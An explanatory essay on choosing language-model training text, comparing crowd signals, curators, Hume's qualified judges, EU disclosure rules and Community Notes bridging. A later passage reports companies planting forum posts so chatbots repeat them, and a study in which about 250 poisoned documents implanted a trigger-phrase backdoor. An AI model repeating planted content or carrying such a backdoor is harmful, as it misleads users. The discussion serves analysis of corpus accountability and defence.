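Biases differ in size. The curator who read essays about assisted dying turned an even split into 60–40, a shift of 10 percentage points. The cyclists' votes turned an even split into nearly 100–0, a shift of almost 50 points. Both cases are invented, but a developer could make the same comparison with real corpora by counting the essays on each side before and after selection. Small biases can also add up, as they did in the school-newspaper study.

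Biases also differ in direction, so mixing sources can reduce some but not others. American news users on Reddit and X lean in opposite political directions, so combining texts from the two sites might make the mix more politically balanced. But both groups are mostly men, so combining them would not correct the gender imbalance.

A curator's bias can be easier to see than a crowd's. A curator can publish a list of the chosen texts, and critics can count how many take each side. A karma threshold is even easier to publish, but a rule like "at least 3 points" doesn't show which opinions it favours. To find out, someone would have to study the voters or the corpus itself. The curator has this advantage only if they publish the list, and a secretive curator could be harder to check than a public rule.

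Gururangan and colleagues don't expect one standard of quality to suit every model. They recommend that developers document their criteria and give their reasons, even if the only reason is that the text was available or improved performance. They also suggest a standard set of tests to reveal what different filters prefer, which would be pointless if all selections were equally biased.

### Hume's qualified judges

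A developer could rely on a group of good judges instead of one curator or everyone who happens to vote. The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a standard of this kind in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He believed that beauty exists in the mind of the person who perceives it, which seems to imply that one person's taste is as good as another's, but he thought nobody really accepts this in extreme cases. To him, ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

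Hume concluded that some people judge better than others, and that the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of the best judges. They need five qualities:

- Good sense allows them to follow a work's reasoning and see how its parts serve its purpose.
- Delicacy allows them to notice small features that other people miss.
- Practice gives them experience with the kind of work they are judging.
- Comparison gives them knowledge of better and worse examples.
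- Freedom from prejudice allows them to set aside their feelings about the writer and consider the audience for whom the work was meant.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. If all the drinkers had voted on whether the wine tasted odd, the two men would have lost.

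Most crowd signals count people's responses whether or not those people have any of these qualities. Hume thought a first reading produces a "flutter or hurry of thought", so a judge should read an important work more than once. In the study of Reddit users' browsing, most votes on posts came from people who had not opened the post.

Hume also trusted time more than immediate popularity. He wrote that prejudice or a famous name can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but that people in Paris and London still admired Homer 2,000 years after the Greeks and Romans did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* interprets his standard as the consensus of qualified judges across many periods and cultures. This is another reason to prefer a work's later sales or citations to its early ones, although neither shows whether the buyers or citing authors were good judges.

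A developer could build a small version of Hume's standard by recruiting 15 experienced readers from different countries and backgrounds, having each read every text twice, and keeping the texts that most of them admired. If 15 independent judges each answer factual questions correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right 99.6% of the time, which is more often than the majority of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. But Hume thought that the judges' agreement sets the standard of taste and that their verdicts are neither true nor false, so he could not defend his judges by their accuracy.

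The obvious difficulty is how to find the judges. Hume called the question "embarrassing", but answered that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems his critics have raised. The definition is circular if good judges are the people who admire good works and good works are the ones good judges admire. If the five qualities identify the judges instead, it takes another good judge to decide whether a particular person is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons. A developer who recruits a panel faces the second problem, because the choice of readers will influence which texts they select.

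In his essay on taste, Hume tells critics to free their minds from all prejudice, yet he calls the Quran a "wild and absurd performance" and assumes that a "peasant or Indian" would greatly admire the crudest painting. A panel of educated Scottish gentlemen in 1757 might have agreed with him on both points, but their agreement would have reflected their shared background, just as agreement on a one-sided forum does.

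Hume allowed for some disagreement among good judges. A reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and the historian Tacitus at 50, and Hume saw no fault in any of these preferences. He thought the same about preferences that come from differences in temperament and from some differences between cultures. If a panel divides because of such differences, the developer has good reason to include both sides' favourites, even if one side is larger.

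### Comparing the signals

The three kinds of neutrality give different answers about the crowd and the curator:

| | Item neutrality | Outcome neutrality | Representative neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karma | Yes, if the developer fixes the rule first | No, if voters lean to one side and vote by agreement | No; US users are younger, more educated and more often men than the public |
| Engagement | Yes for the developer, though the platform influences what people see | Doubtful; Twitter's ranking favoured angrier and more partisan tweets | No; it depends on who uses the platform and how often they react |
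| Wikipedia links | Partly; editors judge the sources | Doubtful; cited news outlets have liberal audiences on average | No; editors are more often men and less often rural |
| Citations | Yes, for a fixed count | Unclear; famous authors and large fields have an advantage | No; only researchers count |
| Bestseller status | Partly; list makers decide which books to track | Doubtful; organised buyers can promote a cause | No; only buyers count, and each extra copy counts again |
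| One curator | No, if they judge text by text | Possible, if they balance the sides | No |
| A panel of judges | No, though each opinion counts for less | Possible, if they balance the sides | Possible, if the developer recruits for it |

Crowd signals have a clear advantage in item neutrality. They protect against a curator's unconscious favouritism, and against critics' suspicion of favouritism even when there is none. The advantage is smaller for Wikipedia links and bestseller lists, because other people have already done some of the curating.

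None of the crowds represents everyone a general-purpose model might affect, and their size doesn't make up for this. A million people who chose to join a forum can be a worse guide to public opinion than 1,000 people picked at random. A developer could recruit a representative panel, but most of its members would lack the practice that Hume wanted in a judge.

A careful curator can achieve better outcome neutrality than a crowd. A curator who hated the congestion charge could still choose 50 essays on each side from the cycling forum's 200 essays about it. They would have to judge which side each essay took and which essays were good enough, so the selection would lose its item neutrality. A threshold filter couldn't make the same correction, because an essay's score doesn't show which side it takes.

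## Who answers for a corpus that a crowd selected?

Suppose a language model tells a teenager that an unproven hormone treatment is safe, and a doctor traces the advice to an essay in the training corpus. The essay had 40 points on a health forum, and the developer had kept every essay with at least 3. Accountability has four parts: the doctor should be able to find out who chose the essay, learn why, challenge the choice and have it corrected.

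### The curator, the crowd, the platform and the developer

If a named curator had picked the essay, the doctor would know whom to write to. The curator could explain the choice, and though the explanation might be an excuse made up afterwards, others could compare it with the curator's other decisions. If the doctor was right, the curator could drop the essay from the next version of the corpus. None of this is possible if the curator is an unnamed contractor who kept no notes.

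The people who upvoted the essay used pseudonyms, gave no reasons and didn't know they were choosing training text. A voter who changed their mind could take back only one point, which would leave the essay far above the threshold.

The doctor can contact the company that runs the platform. The company decides how to rank posts and which votes to discard, and its moderators decide which posts to remove, so it is responsible for part of the score. But an essay can give dangerous medical advice without breaking any of the forum's rules. Even if the platform deletes the essay, the developer still has a copy.

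The developer chose the platform, the signal, the threshold and the exclusions, and only the developer can change the corpus and retrain the model.

| | Identifiable | Can give reasons | Open to challenge | Can correct the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named curator | Yes | Yes, for each text | Yes, if the list of texts is public | Yes, with the developer's agreement |
| Crowd | No | No | No | No |
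| Platform | Yes | Partly, for its ranking and removals | Mostly by its own users, about its own rules | No, only the post or its score |
| Developer | Yes | For the rule, but not for each text | Only if outsiders know the rule | Yes |

The developer can truthfully tell the doctor that readers chose the essay, but those readers cannot answer for the choice. The developer is still responsible for the corpus, though using a crowd to select it makes that responsibility easier to deny. Wikipedia's links are a partial exception, because its editors follow written sourcing rules and argue about them in public.

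Developers have often given few reasons even for decisions that were plainly theirs. Gururangan and colleagues write that there is rarely an explicit justification for the texts a corpus includes, and that OpenAI did not identify the source of the books it used for GPT-3.

### A rule that anyone can rerun

A published threshold has an advantage over a curator's taste because other people can apply it themselves. When OpenAI kept WebText private, two outsiders rebuilt something very close to it from a short description of the rule. Nobody could have done that from a statement that curators had picked essays they admired. Two curators with the same instructions would choose different essays, and one curator might choose differently when tired.

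A fixed rule also lets outsiders check for special treatment. If the corpus includes an essay with 2 points but omits one with 50, the developer either broke the rule or applied an exclusion that they should be able to name. A writer whose work a curator rejected usually has no comparable way to check the decision.

However, rerunning a karma rule requires the old scores, and the platform controls access to them. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, a large archive of its posts that researchers had relied on for years. Even a successful rerun shows only that the developer followed the rule. The doctor in the example already knows that the essay had more than 3 points and wants to know why that was reason enough to train a model on it.

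A curator can get some of the same benefits by publishing written criteria and a record of each decision. A published rule is still more consistent, but a curator can record why a particular text was included.

### When someone buys the votes

The gap in responsibility between the crowd and the developer matters most when some of the votes are fake. If a company pays for votes on its own essay, the buyer stays hidden and the honest voters have done nothing wrong. The platform can say it removed every fake vote it found, and the developer can say they only applied the selection rule. A curator can be corrupted too, and a company would need to win over only one person, but a critic would know whose conflicts of interest to investigate.

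Companies now have a stronger motive to interfere with Reddit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes complaints from the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. They say that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy have been planting posts there in the hope that AI chatbots will repeat them. The moderators now allow discussion of these products only in weekly threads (Jacobs, *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*). They relied on patterns in the posts, so some of their suspicions may be wrong, and one moderator worried about punishing honest members. Planted posts can be hard to recognise because some come from real people who are paid.

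Reddit says its systems revoke close to 2 million inauthentic votes a day and catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (July 2026). Social Media Today gives the vote figure as a daily average over three months, or roughly 180 million votes in total. An earlier post by Reddit's chief executive gave the same vote figure but did not describe the detection systems in detail, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

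Reddit's numbers count only the false votes it caught, so two million could be nearly all false votes or a small share of them. Without a total for all votes, the proportion that are false cannot be calculated. The numbers also don't show whether the false votes went mostly to advertisements, politics or jokes.

Removing a false vote may not undo its effect, because of herding and position bias. Suppose an essay gets 10 false votes in its first hour, rises up the page and attracts 35 real ones. Without the false votes, it would have stayed near the bottom and received 5. If the platform later revokes all 10, the essay still has 35 points and passes a threshold of 30. A developer who copied the scores before the platform acted would record 45. With WebText's threshold of 3, a few false votes could be enough without any real ones.

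The reports about r/biohackers concern what chatbots retrieve when they answer a question, not what models learned in training. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* likewise describes spam written to influence what AI systems "retrieve and cite". A chatbot that searches the web can find a planted post soon after it appears, and stops finding it once moderators have deleted it and search indexes have updated. To influence a model through pretraining, the post must be online when the developer collects the data, survive filtering and compete with billions of other documents. But once the model has been trained on the post, deleting the original has no effect on the model.

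The same posts could reach training corpora. Kumari reports that OpenAI and Google have licences to use Reddit content to improve their AI products. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) also mentions the two companies' content deals. But none of this reporting shows that planted posts or bought votes have changed a trained model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues added harmful documents to the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden fault at every size, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. This undermines the assumption that a very large corpus will dilute anything a company plants in it. However, the fault made a model produce gibberish in response to a particular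 phrase, which is much narrower than making it recommend a product. The team also placed the documents in the data directly, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a karma threshold.

### Borrowing from archives

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, argue that AI developers should learn from archivists' long experience of collecting documents. They describe data collection in machine learning as largely hands-off, with developers gathering whatever is plentiful and dealing with problems later. Archivists instead decide in advance what a collection is for. An archive's mission statement sets out its purpose and the people it serves, and its collection policy turns that purpose into rules about what to acquire and refuse.

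A developer building a corpus of exemplary writing might state that its mission is to show how people with different ways of life treat strangers, rivals and dependants. The collection policy could require letters and memoirs as well as essays, set a minimum for writing from rural areas, list the grounds for exclusion and name the person who handles complaints. The developer could still use karma to find candidates, but would have to explain how a score of 3 served the mission. Someone who found no writing by farmers in the corpus could point to the clause the developer had broken.

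Jo and Gebru also recommend that people at several levels review decisions, that communities help collect material about themselves, and that institutions share the cost through consortia. They don't present archives as neutral, since archives have their own history of leaving people out. The main obstacle is scale. Archivists' methods take a lot of labour, so the proposal suits a small collection of exemplary texts much better than a pretraining corpus, which can contain billions of documents.

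BigScience, an international research project, put some similar ideas into practice. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2022) describe its 1.6-terabyte corpus in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*. Participants, many with knowledge of particular languages or regions, proposed and documented sources that supplied 62% of the text, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl. The participants chose sources, not individual documents, and the project did not set out to collect exemplary conduct. The project still shows that people can take responsibility for the sources of a large corpus.

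### What European law requires developers to publish

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers every stage of training and applies to open models as well as commercial ones. For text, a developer must provide the following:

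- The total amount falls into one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.
- Each large public dataset needs a name and a link, where "large" means more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. If the developer used only part of a dataset, they must indicate their general approach to selecting it.
- For material that the developer crawled, the summary must describe the crawlers, the dates and the kinds of website. It must also list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
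- The developer must also report the use of licensed data, other private datasets, users' data and synthetic text, in varying detail.

The size bands are too wide to tell most corpora apart. A model trained only on GPT-3's expanded WebText, with 19 billion tokens, would fall in the same band as one trained on DCLM-Baseline, which is 200 times larger. The Commission also does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. It says it wanted to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential.

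How much the summary reveals about a crowd signal depends on how the developer obtained the text. If OpenAI built WebText today, it would have to list thousands of domains. The list would probably cover most of the documents, because so many come from a few large publishers. But readers could not tell from the summary that Reddit users had voted for the links, because no field covers how a developer filtered pages from its own crawl. The section on removing illegal content expressly excludes data selection meant to improve a model.

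If a developer used DCLM-Baseline for a large part of its public data, it would have to name the dataset, and readers could then look up how ELI5 votes influenced its selection. A developer that filtered Common Crawl with a private classifier would only have to describe its approach in general terms.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. The office checks whether the developer has filled in the template properly, not whether the selection was fair. The doctor in the example could learn from a summary that the developer had crawled the health forum, if the forum was among the largest domains, but could not use the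 template to have the essay removed.

### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents accompanying the two models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search that ended in January 2026 and found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

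Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five summaries on 242 points, such as whether each answer was complete and easy to understand. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored highest, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, partly because whole sections were missing. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, so small differences in the scores mean little. The scores also measure how well a developer filled in the template. Bria, an image-model company that reported using only licensed data, scored high partly because the template asks for little information about licensed data.

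The same researchers suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. OpenAI's later publications fit that explanation. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September.

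By the start of enforcement, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it said OpenAI might not need a separate one if one model was the base for the other. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the group later raised its count to 80 but still reported vague and incomplete information. It also cited a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

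The summaries are hard to use even when they exist. Kieran Maynard, who has collected some of them on a personal website, notes that there is no official register, that companies publish in different formats, and that the figures are self-reported and unaudited. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's training-data law are broad and stop well short of detailing particular datasets.

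### Quotas, rubrics and public panels

Disclosure helps people criticise a selection, but it doesn't improve the selection by itself. A developer could reduce the power of a dominant crowd by setting a quota for each forum. Suppose a farmers' forum has 10,000 essays that score above a threshold, a nurses' forum has 1,000 and a forum for prison chaplains has 100. Taking every essay above the threshold would give the farmers about 90% of the corpus. Taking the 100 highest-scoring essays from each forum would give each group a third.

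A quota for each community requires the developer to decide which communities count, and it doesn't protect minorities within them. It can also make manipulation easier, because a few bought votes have much more effect in a small forum than in a large one. Quotas for datasets, languages and subjects are well tested, since developers already set them in their training mixes. Equal shares for communities with different values are mostly still a proposal.

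Developers have used published scoring rubrics on a very large scale. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) prints the instructions given to Llama 3 for FineWeb-Edu. The model awarded each page up to five points for educational value, with an emphasis on material suitable for schools, and the team kept pages that scored at least 3. A critic can see what the rubric rewards and object that a moving eulogy would score badly.

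The instructions also told Llama 3 to justify each score briefly. But Llama 3 rated only about half a million pages, and the classifier that rated the rest gives only scores. So for nearly every page in the corpus, there is a public standard and a score but no explanation of the score. The explanations Llama 3 did give may not describe what led it to its scores.

A public panel could represent the public and give reasons for its choices. Suppose a developer recruits 200 people at random and each reads 50 texts of about 1,500 words, which might take five or six hours. If 10 people read every text, the panel can judge 1,000 texts, or about 1.5 million words. That is far too little for a pretraining corpus, but it could be enough for a small set of examples used later in training. Panel members could write a sentence explaining each decision, which the developer could publish.

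In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for an AI system's behaviour, rather than choose texts. Anthropic then trained a model to follow the rules that had support across opinion groups. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The researchers still had to merge similar proposals and reword them for training, so their judgment affected the result. The experiment shows that a public panel can influence training, but it didn't test whether a panel would choose good texts.

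### Rewarding agreement across camps

The simple bridging rule in the farmers and conservationists example rewarded approval from both groups, but someone had to define the groups first. X's Community Notes system infers the division from people's ratings.

Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's earlier title. It predicts each rating r as follows:

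r = μ + user term + note term + (user factor × note factor)

Here μ is the overall average. The user term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The user factor places each rater on a scale that the program finds from patterns of disagreement, and in the United States this scale roughly follows the left-right divide. The note factor shows which end of that scale a note appeals to. The predicted rating goes up when the two factors have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. The note term is the approval that remains after the model has accounted for raters' viewpoints and generosity.

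Suppose μ is 0.3, every user term is 0, and raters fall into a left group with a factor of −1 and a right group with a factor of +1. Four fifths of the raters are on the left:

| | Left group's average | Right group's average | Average of all ratings | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.79 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.25 + (−1 × −0.40) = 0.95 for a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 for one on the right. Note A has the higher average only because most raters are on the left. Note B has the higher note term. Under its standard rule, X shows a note publicly once that term reaches about 0.40, so only B would appear.

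The real program has to estimate all these values at once. It penalises large values, and large note terms more heavily than large factors, so it attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high term only when people who usually disagree with each other have rated it well.

Agreement across camps has coincided with truth in at least one area, though it does not guarantee it. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a note cut a post's later reposts by nearly half. The reduction over a post's whole life was only a little over a tenth, because notes usually arrived after most of the sharing had happened. This delay would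 matter less for a training corpus, since a developer can wait for the crowd's judgment.

The rule's more serious limitation is what it leaves out. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that X had left more than 90% of the notes people wrote unpublished. In *Algorithmic Resolution of Crowd-sourced Moderation on X in Polarized Settings across Countries* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes and compared the raters' positions with political data from 13 countries. They found that X's model correctly identified the main political division in each country but, by design, failed to act on the most polarising content. A developer who selected essays this way might get many fair-minded accounts of wetlands and very few strong arguments about abortion. The developer could ask readers whether an opponent's essay argues fairly rather than whether they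 agree with it, but that would need testing.

Bridging does not guarantee neutral outcomes either. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They argue that bias among the raters cannot explain the gap, because a note needs support from both sides, and conclude that Republicans shared more misleading posts. Whether someone accepts this result may depend on whether they judge neutrality by the process or by equal numbers.

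A bridging rule is also open to manipulation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could stop helpful notes from appearing. Simulated raters may behave differently from real ones, and X has other safeguards, but the result is plausible because a rule that requires agreement gives each camp something close to a veto. Buying approval for a bad text would probably be harder under a bridging rule than under karma, because the buyer would need raters who seemed to belong to both camps, but blocking a good text might be easier.

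Nobody appears to have selected a pretraining corpus with a bridging rule. The nearest experiments come from later stages of training. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on. Group members were more likely to reject a statement if the model had produced it without using their opinions. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that AI systems write notes and learn from the ratings those notes receive, while people make the final decision about which notes appear.

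A developer could not apply the Community Notes formula to karma, because the formula requires each person's ratings of many texts, and Reddit publishes a total for each post without showing who voted. X releases its ratings under pseudonyms, along with its code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. To do the same for training text, a developer would need a platform's private voting records or a new group of raters who had agreed to take part.
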